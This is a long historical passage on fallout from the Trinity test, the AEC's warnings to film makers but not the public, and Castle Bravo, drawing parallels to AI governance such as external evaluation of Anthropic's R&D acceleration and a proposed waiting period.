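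The date was also hard to change. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, in Germany, and Groves ordered the test for 16 July so that Truman would know whether he had a working bomb. Rain arrived during the night. Firing on schedule at 4 a.m. would have let the rain wash fallout down onto the surrounding country, so the leaders put safety ahead of secrecy and waited for the storm to pass, although more people would then be awake to see the flash. At about 4.45 the forecaster called the weather at 5.30 "possible but not ideal", and they went ahead rather than postpone the test to another day.

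### The readings in inhabited places

The cloud broke into three parts, and the highest drifted northeast at 14 miles an hour. Little fallout landed in the first 10 to 15 miles. At 8.30 Magee, who had helped to write the forecast, measured 20 R an hour in a canyon about 20 miles from the explosion. The scientists renamed it Hot Canyon. At about the same time, a monitor four miles east of the hamlet of Bingham measured 6.5 R an hour, and at 9.05 Hoffman recorded 15 R an hour, exactly the limit, seven miles east of Bingham. He ordered no evacuation because the high readings came from land that the project believed to be empty.

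By then the monitoring was somewhat disorganized. Arthur Breslow's radio failed, so he drove off to find another. He saw a layer of sand-like dust across the valley ahead and realized he had left his respirator behind, so he closed the car windows and breathed through a slice of bread. At Bingham, a member of Hoffman's own team was telling the monitors they were wasting their time. Hoffman dismissed the soldiers at about 1 p.m.

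The next day the doctors found the Ratliffs, a couple living with their young grandson about a mile from Hot Canyon, whom the surveys before the test had missed. They decided against moving the family. Hempelmann later estimated the Ratliffs' gamma exposure over the first two weeks at 47 R, when the ordinary standard allowed 1.4 R. Rain had fallen the night after the test, and he noted that they might have been drinking radioactive water ever since. His colleagues sampled the water, but apparently none of them mentioned a risk to the family. Mr Ratliff later described ground and fence posts that looked "frosted" for several days. His house dogs' paws became raw and bled. Up to 600 cattle in the region showed radiation damage, and the Army bought 75 of the worst affected.

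Hempelmann reported that the Ratliffs were in excellent health, but this was little evidence that the fallout had not harmed them. Their 47 R corresponds to a little under half a gray, which is too low to cause radiation sickness even when received all at once, and any cancer would have taken years to appear. Other families, and a girls' camp at Ruidoso that received significant fallout, were not visited. Long afterwards, Hempelmann said that a few people had probably received too much radiation, but that neither they nor the project could prove it, and "we just assumed we got away with it".

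### What Groves learned and what the public learned

On 17 July, newspapers in the region carried an Associated Press story in which the commander of the local air base announced that "high explosive and pyrotechnics" had blown up in a remote area, injuring nobody. Los Alamos had prepared a second version, which said the exploding ammunition dump contained poison-gas shells, in case it had to evacuate people for a day, but never used it.

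Four days later Warren reported to Groves that the dust had been "potentially a very serious hazard" over a band nearly 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended that any future test take place where nobody lived within 150 miles. He was blunter the next day in a private letter to Nolan, writing that in a steady wind "we would have had a high mortality". Monitors had found 30 to 40 R near "a lot of houses" and a total of 230 R in one canyon. When Warren's colleagues telephoned Groves, worried about a family that was almost certainly the Ratliffs, Groves said there was nothing he could do.

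Groves therefore knew within a week. The test became public after Hiroshima, and reporters toured the crater in September, but the readings from the surrounding country were not made public. *The Public Health Crisis Conceptual Model*, a study of the test as a public health emergency, cites a bibliography that includes a Los Alamos report, marked "secret", on contamination throughout New Mexico.

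From 1948 the AEC paid scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to survey the area. Joseph Hamilton, the radiation expert who proposed the work, argued that the government might need data for legal claims and, more important in his view, that the military would learn what happens when fission products contaminate large areas. The first survey covered 1,130 square miles and found no significant immediate danger outside the crater, though its report said it would be "rash to conclude" that no harm would appear years later. A 1951 report mentioned "many potential long term insidious hazards" and found that plants had taken up more radioactive material in 1950 than in 1949. By 1957 the researchers had found plutonium in soil 88 miles away and decided the contaminated area was larger than they had first thought.

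These scientists took the possibility of late harm more seriously than the people who ran the test did. But they sampled soil, plants, rodents and livestock, so they could not tell whether the residents were falling ill. Most of their reports weren't classified, but they had a small circulation, and few people outside the nuclear programme knew of them. In 2010 the CDC published what the National Security Archive describes as the first public government report to explain and map the radiation. It found that exposure rates in public areas had reached 10,000 times what the rules now allow. It gave no figure for how many people were harmed, because nobody had worked out the doses from contaminated air, water and food.

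### Infant deaths in 1945

In October 1947 Kathryn Behnke, a chiropractor in Roswell, New Mexico, wrote to Warren that she remembered about 35 infant deaths there in August 1945, the month after the test. Warren's assistant, Fred Bryan, replied that he could find no relevant data and assured her that the public was in no danger. Tucker and Alvarez found that he had not looked at the state's vital statistics. Soon afterwards a state official sent Los Alamos the figures, which put the infant death rate in 1945 at 38 per cent above the rate in 1946. A Los Alamos scientist forwarded them to Bryan in January 1948 with the comment that they would not be much help.

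Seventy years later, Tucker and Alvarez analysed the state and federal records. Infant mortality in New Mexico fell steadily between 1940 and 1960, except in 1945. The rate was 89.1 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1944, 100.8 in 1945 and 78.2 in 1946. The monthly rate reached 152.3 in August 1945 and 187.8 in September. They report that the risk of death was 56 per cent higher from August to October, with a probability of less than 0.0001 per cent that this was due to chance. In the counties where monitors had measured fallout, the rate rose by an average of 21 per cent in 1945.

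The evidence that fallout caused this striking rise is weak. The probability comes from a private communication with an epidemiologist, so readers cannot check the calculation, and it rules out only random fluctuation. An outbreak of infectious disease could produce the same peak. Tucker and Alvarez looked for unusual heat, rain and floods and found none, but they do not report checking for epidemics. In their figures, the unpublished rate for 1945 is also about a third higher than the published one. Rates for a single town also swing widely. In Roswell the rate fell by 27 per cent from 1943 to 1944, rose by 52 per cent in 1945 and fell by 56 per cent in 1946, so the rate in the year of the test was only about 11 per cent higher than in 1943.

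Bryan's answer to Behnke was indefensible, whatever killed the children. He told her there was no danger without looking into it, and she had no way to check.

### The cancer estimates

In 2020 the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) published the first detailed estimate of the doses and the cancers. Simon, Bouville and colleagues (2020), in *Estimated Radiation Doses Received by New Mexico Residents*, started from the readings monitors took in the first weeks. They worked out how much of each of 63 radioactive isotopes landed in each of the state's 721 voting precincts, then estimated how much reached people from the ground, the air, water, milk, meat and vegetables. To find out what New Mexicans ate in 1945, their colleagues interviewed elderly residents between 2015 and 2017. The calculation covers the first year, in which people received more than 90 per cent of their lifetime dose from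 the fallout.

In the five counties with the heaviest fallout, the average thyroid dose for a child aged one or two was 170 milligray, compared with 11 milligray in the rest of the state. The thyroid received far more radiation than other organs because it collects iodine, including radioactive iodine. Simon and colleagues concluded that only small areas immediately northeast of the test site received exposures that were significant compared with natural radiation.

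Cahoon, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Projected Cancer Risks to Residents of New Mexico from Exposure to Trinity*, turned these doses into cancers. For each group of residents and type of cancer they added up, over every year of age *a* from the end of the latency period to 90,

*py*(*a*) × [*w* × *B*(*a*) × ERR + (1 − *w*) × EAR].

Here *py* is the number of people alive at that age and *B* is the baseline, the rate of the cancer without fallout. ERR, the excess relative risk, is the fraction by which radiation raises the baseline. EAR, the excess absolute risk, is a number of extra cases that doesn't depend on the baseline. The coefficients come mostly from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Japanese and American baselines differ, and nobody knows for certain which kind of excess carries over from one population to the other, so the weight *w* combines ERR and EAR. For thyroid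 cancer *w* is 1, so only ERR is used.

The calculated risk depends heavily on age at exposure. For a woman exposed at 30 or older, the excess relative risk of thyroid cancer is 1.05 per gray. For someone younger, this is multiplied by exp(0.83 × *d*), where *d* is the number of decades by which she was under 30. A girl of eighteen months (*d* = 2.85) who received 0.17 gray, the average in the worst-hit counties, has an excess relative risk of 1.05 × 0.17 × 10.6, or about 1.9, which makes her risk nearly three times the baseline. For a woman who received the average adult dose in the same counties, the increase is about 4 per cent.

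Cahoon and colleagues estimate that, by 2034, fallout will have caused between 290 and 1,000 cancers among the roughly 581,000 people who lived in New Mexico in 1945. Thyroid cancer accounts for 80 to 530 of them, and other solid tumours for most of the rest. More than 70 per cent of these estimated cancers fall in Guadalupe, Lincoln, San Miguel, Socorro and Torrance counties, where fallout may account for 17 to 58 per cent of thyroid cancers among the 1945 residents.

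Across the state, such an excess would be impossible to detect. The same people will have about 183,000 solid cancers other than thyroid and minor skin cancers, and a number of that size varies by about 430 through chance alone, which is more than the middle estimate of 310 extra cases. In the five counties, the estimated excess of thyroid cancer is well above chance variation. The middle estimate is 150 extra cases and the lowest is 60, while the baseline of about 270 cases varies by only about 16. A good cancer registry that tracked the exposed population could probably have detected this excess, but New Mexico had no tumour registry for the first 30 years after the test.

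Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety, in *National Cancer Institute Continues Federal Government’s False Narrative about Trinity Test*, objects that the researchers interviewed only 210 people about life in a state of some 580,000. Interviews with 210 well-chosen people can give a fair idea of an average diet. The bigger problems are that they were recalling what they ate seventy years earlier and may not have included families with unusual habits or water supplies. The cancer estimate also leaves out children exposed in the womb and does not apply to the Navajo Nation or neighbouring states. Some experts halve the estimated risk when people receive radiation slowly, as they do from fallout. Cahoon and colleagues did not, which made their estimate higher than it would otherwise have been.

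### Fallout in 46 states

Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, modelled the fallout using a weather reanalysis, which combines old weather observations with a modern forecasting model to reconstruct the state of the atmosphere hour by hour. They released nine million simulated particles from the mushroom cloud into the reconstructed winds and tracked them for ten days as gravity and rain brought them down on a grid of squares about 10 kilometres across.

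In the simulation, fallout reached 46 of the 48 states then in the Union within ten days, all except Washington and Oregon. The simulation also put some fallout south and west of the site in the first two days. Ten more runs, each with a slightly different version of the atmosphere, tested how much the result depended on the weather data. Six gave 46 states and four gave 45. Radioactive strawboard from mills in Indiana and Iowa is physical evidence that the fallout travelled far.

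The model's accuracy is harder to judge for Trinity because no national network of monitoring stations existed in 1945. Philippe and colleagues checked the model against NCI estimates for later tests in Nevada. For tests on towers, 97 per cent of the model's county estimates were within a factor of ten of the NCI's, and 59 per cent were within a factor of two. The broad path of the Trinity cloud is probably right, but the estimate for any one county could be substantially wrong.

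They also used a yield of 24.8 kilotons, from a recent reassessment at Los Alamos, instead of the official 21. This raises their totals by about 18 per cent, because the amount of radioactive material they start with is proportional to the yield. The change makes little difference to the NCI's doses, which are based on readings from the ground.

### Where the studies conflict

Philippe and colleagues' map of 46 states shows where fallout landed but gives no doses or health effects, so it isn't a map of harm and doesn't contradict the NCI's finding that significant exposures were confined to a small area. It does show fallout in 45 other states, which the NCI left out. If risk is proportional to dose even at the lowest doses, the very small doses in those states caused some additional cancers, and neither study estimates how many.

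The infant deaths are much harder to reconcile with the NCI's doses. The NCI estimates that the average dose to a baby's bone marrow in the first year was about 5 milligray in the five worst-hit counties and about 0.1 milligray in the rest of the state, which includes Roswell. The lower dose is a tenth of a year's natural exposure. Babies are more sensitive to radiation than adults, but acute illness generally takes hundreds of milligray. Either the dose estimates for Roswell are too low by a factor of hundreds or more, or something other than radiation killed most of those children. The second explanation seems much more likely. Tucker and Alvarez, who wrote before the estimates came out, doubted that anyone could still reconstruct the doses from food and water, and the NCI cannot prove them wrong.

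No physical or biological test today can measure what a person's thyroid absorbed in 1945, so better science will not close the gap. Of the 63 isotopes in the NCI's calculation, 54 have half-lives under three months. Most of the people exposed have died, nobody recorded their cancers for three decades, and the monitors never measured their milk. Better wind reconstructions can improve the map of where fallout landed, but they can't show what a particular family drank that summer. At least some of the missing measurements were feasible in 1945, since Hempelmann's team took samples of the Ratliffs' water.

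### Time for safety work

Trinity's fallout was a foreseeable harm. Frisch and Peierls had described the danger in 1940, and two scientists had made a roughly correct forecast for this test. Planners took the danger seriously enough to station soldiers near Bingham, but they put the date of a conference and the secrecy of the project ahead of it. They knew enough to warn people, although no one at Los Alamos could have calculated the size of the cancer risk.

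The OpenAI scientist Alex Zhao used the fear that Trinity would ignite the atmosphere to argue that a race with China would lead governments to take excessive risks with AI. The fallout from the test is a better example, because the deadline cut into the time for safety work. Hirschfelder and Magee's memorandum came only thirty days before the explosion. But the pressure came from the war with Japan and Truman's upcoming meeting with Stalin, not from a race with another laboratory, as Germany had surrendered in May.

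In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause, but his plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training.

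Trinity isn't part of that proposal, but its dates give an idea of the harms and benefits such a wait can have. A wait of 60 to 90 days from the fallout memorandum would have moved the test to between 15 August and 14 September 1945. Japan announced its surrender on 14 August, after the United States had dropped two atomic bombs, the second of the type tested at Trinity. Planners in June would have expected a delay that long to mean more weeks of war. An AI company that waits loses ground to competitors, and a government may fear losing ground to another country.

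With the extra weeks, surveyors might have found the Ratliffs, and the monitors might have had working radios. But the most valuable precaution would have taken hardly any time. On the afternoon of 16 July, Groves had the men, vehicles and readings he needed to warn ranching families not to drink rainwater or fresh milk for a few weeks, while the radioactive iodine decayed. Secrecy prevented that warning, and a later test date would not have changed this. A mandatory 60-day wait in AI has the same weakness if the people who learn of a danger during it have no duty to tell anyone.

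David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry has bent to its own advantage (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can absorb the cost of assessments and outside tests more easily than a small one, and the company proposing the rules is among the leaders. The charge is least convincing for the waiting period, which would bind the companies with the strongest models first. At Trinity, the doctors who set the exposure thresholds two days before the test worked for the organisation that wanted to hold it. That is a reason to keep AI companies from setting their own thresholds, but having no thresholds would not solve the problem.

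A commercial AI release differs from a secret wartime test in ways that mostly help the public. Customers know they are using the product, researchers and journalists can examine it, and people it harms can sue. The company can also withdraw or change a model, whereas nobody could recall the fallout over New Mexico. But these protections begin only at release. Amodei's waiting period concerns an earlier stage, when a company uses a new model internally to build its successor and outsiders have nothing to examine. The company's own staff then measure the risk and decide how much is too much, much as Hoffman and the doctors did, unless the evaluators inside the company answer to someone else.

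## Kodak's fogged film: who was warned about fallout

The Army kept its fallout readings from New Mexico secret, but within weeks some of the fallout had reached Eastman Kodak's customers in the packaging of X-ray film. Six years later, the Atomic Energy Commission was giving Kodak and the rest of the film industry advance warnings of fallout, while the government told the public there was nothing to worry about.

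### Spots on X-ray film

Before the war, Kodak had learned that radioactive packaging could ruin film and that recycled cardboard sometimes contained material from the radium industry. It therefore arranged for a mill in Indiana to make its board from carefully selected raw materials, according to *Kodak Film Fogged by the Trinity Test (1945)*, a page by ORAU, a research consortium in Tennessee.

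Soon after the bombing of Hiroshima, fogged spots appeared on Kodak's X-ray film. Julian Webb, a Kodak physicist, traced them to strawboard (a stiff card made from straw) that the mill at Vincennes, on the Wabash River, had produced on 6 August 1945. Film packed with this board showed spots after about two weeks.

The radioactive spots on the board matched cerium-141, a fission product, in energy, half-life and chemistry. They emitted beta particles, which are fast electrons, with a maximum energy of about 0.6 MeV, and their radioactivity halved in about 30 days. Chemical tests on ash from the board pointed to the rare earths, a group of metals that includes cerium. Radium had been the obvious candidate, but radium and several of the elements it decays into emit alpha particles, and Webb found none. Radium also has a half-life of 1,600 years, so a speck of it would have lost almost none of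 its radioactivity in a year.

That left the question of how it got into the board. Webb thought the most likely answer was that the wind had carried it from the Trinity test, more than 1,000 miles away, and that it had entered the mill with the river water. The same contamination turned up in strawboard from a mill in Iowa, as Newser's *Kodak Was Baffled by Damaged Film. The Truth Lay Far, Far Away* recounts, so the fault did not lie with one supplier. (In 1997 both a Kodak spokesman and a senator blamed corn husks, which is a good example of how the details of this story have drifted.)

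Webb did not publish until 1949, because he recognised that the information was sensitive. Los Alamos knew of his discovery by 1947, when one of its consultants wrote to him to ask for more details. Kodak meanwhile installed air samplers in its ventilation intakes.

Film revealed this contamination partly because it records exposure over time. Each beta particle that passes through the emulsion can alter a few grains of silver salt, and the changes accumulate until someone develops the film. A speck too weak to notice in a brief check with a Geiger counter can still leave a clear mark after two weeks in the same box. Kodak also had a baseline, since it had gone to some trouble to get clean board and knew what unspoiled film looked like. Its customers all over the country complained when something was wrong. No public body was making comparable measurements outside New Mexico in 1945.

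Fogged film was a poor measure of the danger to people. Most beta particles from a speck on a box would not get through a person's skin to the organs. The main danger was radioactive iodine in milk, which later caused thyroid cancers, and nobody could judge that risk from the film. So an official could consistently believe that fallout would spoil film but leave people unharmed.

### Warnings for film makers

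The AEC began testing in Nevada in January 1951. A snowstorm then brought fallout down on Rochester, where Kodak measured radiation at 25 times the normal level, according to Deseret News' *Film manufacturers told of 50s fallout while public was not*. The AEC at first dismissed Kodak's complaint but gave way when the company threatened to sue, according to Imaging Resource's *Not-so-secret atomic tests* (2013). The AEC promised "advance information on future tests", including where fallout was likely to land, and extended the warnings to the whole photographic industry.

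By that autumn the AEC was planning to monitor fallout at 50 or more places around the country. It expected no health hazard beyond the test area, but wanted the measurements to help it judge the hazards of future tests and protect sensitive industries, naming only photography.

The best evidence of how the warnings worked is *Cooperation with the Photographic Industry*, an internal memo by the head of the AEC's Health and Safety Laboratory in New York (Eisenbud, 1954). Eisenbud explained that the industry had a technical committee with security clearances, which received secret and confidential information. Webb was a member. William Babbitt, the secretary of the trade association, got less sensitive material. During the Nevada tests of spring 1953, Eisenbud's staff were in touch with Babbitt and the Weather Bureau daily for several days after each explosion, including weekends. They told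 Babbitt which way the cloud would probably travel and where fallout would probably land, with or without rain.

Eisenbud wrote the memo because the service had since got worse. The spring 1954 tests were in the Pacific, which some people had thought too far away to affect film makers. Most of that season's warnings arrived after the contamination had begun. One company, told that the tests would run until the end of June, decided it couldn't wait and started making photographic paper just before contaminated rain fell. The tests ended within about a week. Another had to shut down twice because of radioactive water, both times when the AEC had said to expect no significant fallout. Kodak put its measurable losses since the start of 1951 at $276,701.

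### Why waiting worked

A warning was valuable to a film manufacturer because much of the radioactivity would decay on its own. Iodine-131 has a half-life of 8 days, so it falls to an eighth of its original amount in 24 days and to about a thousandth in 80. A manufacturer could store suspect materials for a few months and then use them.

Waiting for the radioactivity to decay worked less well for cerium-141, the substance that had spoiled the film in 1945. At the 30-day half-life Webb measured, about 16 per cent of it remains after 80 days, and it takes 300 days to fall to a thousandth. Film makers therefore needed to know which substances had fallen as well as when.

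Dairies could have used the same method if someone had warned them about the fallout. They could have turned contaminated milk into cheese or powder and stored it until the iodine had decayed.

### What came out in 1997

*U.S. Warned Film Plants, Not Public, About Nuclear Fallout* (Wald, 1997), a New York Times article, brought the arrangement to wide attention. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, the advocacy group that accuses the AEC of concealing the danger of milk, had found it in government papers, including an AEC summary of its dealings with the photographic industry during 1951. The government had declassified the papers in the 1980s, and they became public through an "openness initiative" by Hazel O'Leary, a former energy secretary.

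Kodak's spokesman said that nobody still at the company knew whether the government had warned it. Thomas Dufficy, the head of the trade association, confirmed that his industry had received regular warnings. But he had joined only in 1967, after American atmospheric testing had ended, so he had no first-hand knowledge of the 1950s. Eisenbud's memo is much stronger evidence, because he was describing his own work at the time.

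The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Testing at Nevada Test Site, 1950-60* (1998) records a subcommittee hearing held the next day. Senator Tom Harkin asked, "Where, I ask, were the maps for dairy farmers?" Harkin had grown up in a part of Iowa with heavy fallout, had lost part of his thyroid to surgery and had a brother who died of thyroid cancer. He told Wald that the only explanation he could think of was that officials did not want the public to turn against the tests.

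Senator Harry Reid was more forgiving. He believed nobody had knowingly exposed citizens to risk. He thought well-meaning scientists and politicians had assured themselves and everyone else that the risk was negligible, and that their mistake was to go ahead before they understood enough. Reid represented Nevada, and his statement went on to apply the same lesson to a plan to bury nuclear waste there, which may be why this view appealed to him.

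The documents show that the AEC expected fallout far from Nevada and was willing to share its forecasts with an industry that had lost money and threatened to sue. They don't show whether the officials who sent the warnings believed that people were in danger. The AEC's expectation of no health hazard in autumn 1951 supports Reid, at least for that year. Evidence about what the AEC knew of contaminated milk would help answer that question more directly than anything it told Kodak.

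Military secrecy probably also explains part of the AEC's behaviour. Test dates were secret, and an enemy could learn something about a weapon from its fallout. But the 1953 forecasts went to Babbitt, a trade association's secretary who received none of the secret or confidential material. It is hard to see why state health departments could not have received them too.

Information about the spread of fallout was also public. Webb's article had been in print since 1949, and Exaly's *Citation Report*, a list of later papers that cite it, includes a 1951 paper in *Science* about radioactive snow at Ann Arbor, Michigan. A diligent reader could have learned that fallout reached the Midwest, but not when the next cloud would arrive or that it might be worth keeping cows indoors.

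### Anthropic's redactions

Early knowledge of AI hazards is also unevenly spread. None of the sources quoted here compares this to the film industry's warnings, so the comparisons that follow are this report's own.

In August 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, begin examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If AI speeds up that research a lot, people have less time to find the faults in one model before the next arrives. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would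 not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Readers can check only part of the reasoning. According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and tell readers whether its findings depended on them. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies and, except where it noted otherwise, had no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. The later project went further into how a company trains its models, so heavier redaction is not surprising.

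The AEC's conduct has a closer parallel in a risk report that Anthropic published in August. In it, the company told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and called a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

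As in the 1950s, the public got a more reassuring version than insiders had, but the gap was much smaller. Anthropic's public sentence agreed with its private central estimate but left out the doubt around it. The company also showed the private version to an outsider, who described the difference about three months later, whereas the film industry's warnings took 46 years to become widely known.

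Fallout physically reached Kodak, but a model that a company uses only internally leaves no such trace for outsiders to find. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up apart from one jump, but the unreleased models ruled that out. An AI company therefore has more control over what outsiders can discover than the AEC had over what Webb could discover, which makes access like METR's more important.

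### When it makes sense to tell only some people

Selective disclosure can be the right policy, most clearly in software security. When researchers use AI to find a flaw in a program, they usually tell its maintainers first and publish the details later, because publishing at once would help attackers before a fix existed. The maintainers can repair the program for all its users, including those who never hear about the flaw.

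The AEC's warnings had neither of these justifications. Kodak could use a forecast to protect its film, but that did not protect a family drinking contaminated milk. Publishing a fallout map would not have made the fallout worse. The AEC could reasonably have worried about causing needless alarm and about forecasts as unreliable as those of 1954, but a rough warning would still have let people decide for themselves whether to be careful.

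Anthropic's redactions fall somewhere between the two. If the hidden evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could increase the danger METR was measuring. That is a serious reason to withhold it, and the AEC had no such reason. Without the right to redact, Anthropic might also have refused METR access, and nobody outside the company would know even the conclusions. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have been published otherwise.

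However, Anthropic decided what to hide, and the redactions that keep rivals from speeding up also protect its lead over them. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced the decision. The company also has no fix to deliver at the end of a waiting period, as a software maintainer would, so nothing obliges it to publish later.

The British House of Commons committee that covers business and technology has asked for the full report. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter of the same title. He accepted that there was a case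 for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this was no reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

Byrne's argument is stronger. The risk of helping competitors is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to stop a few legislators from reading it in confidence. They might leak it or need help understanding it. But the AEC shared bomb-test secrets with a committee of film manufacturers. Anthropic also already works with the British government's AI Security Institute, which could read the evidence and advise Parliament if the company would rather not hand over a copy.

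## Castle Bravo: a wrong yield estimate and denied fallout

Castle Bravo, the largest nuclear explosion the United States has set off, began the Pacific tests that caught film makers off guard in spring 1954. It took place at 6.45 a.m. on 1 March at Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, which the United States governed as a United Nations trust territory. The bomb's designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached people 110 miles away within hours, and two weeks later a fishing boat carried some to Japan.

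The wrong yield estimate and the fallout were two separate mistakes, though popular accounts often treat the fallout as a result of the wrong yield. The bomb's designers did not expect the yield error, but several people had warned about the fallout.

### How lithium-7 raised the yield

Mike, the first hydrogen bomb the United States tested, was the size of a building and used liquid fuel. Bravo used a solid fuel, lithium deuteride, which made the bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry. About 40 per cent of its lithium was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014), and the rest was lithium-7, which has one more neutron.

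The lithium is there to supply tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits into tritium and helium and releases 4.8 MeV. The designers counted on this reaction but treated lithium-7 as inert. In fact lithium-7 also produces tritium:

neutron + lithium-7 → tritium + helium-4 + neutron.

This reaction absorbs about 2.5 MeV, so only a fast neutron can cause it. Fusing deuterium with tritium releases neutrons of about 14 MeV, which is more than enough. The lithium-7 reaction also releases a neutron, which can make more tritium or split uranium elsewhere in the bomb.

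Much of the extra energy therefore came from fission. Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, attributes 10 of the 15 megatons to fission. Fission leaves 57 grams of fission products per kiloton, so Bravo produced about 570 kilograms, compared with a little over one kilogram at Trinity.

The exact reason the designers discounted lithium-7 is still classified, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Wellerstein doubts that they overlooked it, because they were already planning to test lithium-7 as a fuel and didn't expect much from it.

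They knew that their estimate was uncertain. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, cites a radio message of 18 February 1954 that gave the task force running the test an upper limit for the yield, which was high enough to include 15 megatons. The task force's policy was to use the upper limit when protecting people and the most likely yield when protecting equipment. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had kept aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion, which may have saved their crews.

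### Officials who expected no fallout

The high yield made the fallout worse, but Kunkle and Ristvet argue that a bomb of the predicted size would also have contaminated the inhabited atolls. Their evidence is a later test in the same series, Union, which yielded 7 megatons. Its cloud still rose to 94,000 feet and was 45 miles across within ten minutes. (Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the agency, so they were writing about their own institutions, but this finding hardly flatters the planners.)

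Bravo produced so much fallout largely because it exploded on a coral reef. Its fireball drew up about ten million tons of pulverised coral, which formed grains heavy enough to fall within hours. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton test of 1961 produced far less fallout because only 1.5 megatons came from fission and the fireball never touched the ground.

The planners should have learned this from the Mike test in 1952. Mike yielded 10.4 megatons, more than anyone expected of Bravo, and also exploded on a reef. Merril Eisenbud, the AEC official who had organised the fallout warnings for photographic film manufacturers, gave an account of it at a 1967 conference (DASA 2024, a transcript published by the Defense Atomic Support Agency). Before Mike, an Air Force officer had extrapolated from small tests in Nevada and predicted lethal doses of hundreds or even thousands of rads (a rad is 0.01 gray)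 hundreds of miles away. Eisenbud's group was slightly less pessimistic. The task force still saw no need to monitor beyond the test atoll, so Eisenbud got the Navy's support for a wider search. The search found nothing because the fallout had landed in the sea. *Castle Bravo at 60* (Wellerstein 2014) adds that the wind blew most of it north, while the surviving map covers only the south.

Over the next two years, an influential group of officers and civilians insisted that Mike had produced no fallout. They said most of the debris was probably in outer space, and Eisenbud recalled that "there even were calculations to prove it". He wanted measurements, and on the day of Bravo his staff were dropping drums of thick oil from aircraft off the coast of Florida to see whether the slicks would hold together long enough to catch fallout at sea. The method worked, but by then Bravo had left fallout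 on land that could be measured.

Some people had trouble believing in fallout even when it landed on them. Theodore Taylor, a bomb designer, told the same conference about a 1951 test in the Pacific, after which beads of steel from the vaporised tower tinkled onto the base's roofs and rolled down the gutters. After a shower, his hair still gave off 2 roentgens (R) per hour. People discussed whether to cancel that evening's film, and someone decided it could go ahead.

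It is less clear that the planners had a forecast that should have stopped Bravo. An Air Force officer named Lulejian wrote afterwards that simply scaling up the Nevada results would have put Rongelap, the nearest atoll with a village, in the fallout's path. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that Navy scientists had done this months earlier and their map showed the inhabited atolls well clear of danger. But the planners had little confidence in the method, which used the fallout from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in a desert to predict the fallout from a multi-megaton one on a wet reef. Their uncertainty was a good reason to prepare for the worst.

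They made few such preparations. According to Eisenbud, the AEC recommended keeping ships ready to evacuate the islanders, but the request was refused on the grounds that there couldn't be enough fallout to justify it. Kunkle and Ristvet confirm that the Pacific command declined to supply the ships. The task force planned to evacuate the islanders with its patrol destroyers instead, but these were hours away and had other duties. It also kept an interpreter at the naval base on Kwajalein, another atoll.

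Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told reporters on 31 March that the wind had shifted. The task force objected within days, because the forecast had been only about 10 degrees off at the heights that mattered, which was a normal error. Strauss's explanation has lasted anyway, and Wellerstein repeated it in a 2014 article. The fallout on Rongelap came from the top of the cloud, in the stratosphere, which the planners had not taken seriously enough. Some critics instead accuse the commanders of knowing that low-level winds were blowing towards Rongelap, but those winds were slow, and particles soon fell out of them into the trade winds, which carried them back to Bikini.

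### Fifty hours on Rongelap

A fine powder began to fall on Rongelap at about 10 a.m. The schoolteacher, Billiet Edmond, dismissed his classes at 11.30 and watched it turn the leaves of the coconut trees white. Nobody had told the islanders what to do about fallout. Jabwe, the local health practitioner, guessed that the powder had contaminated the water and told people not to drink it. Some drank it anyway. There was a drought, and the water ration was half a litre a day.

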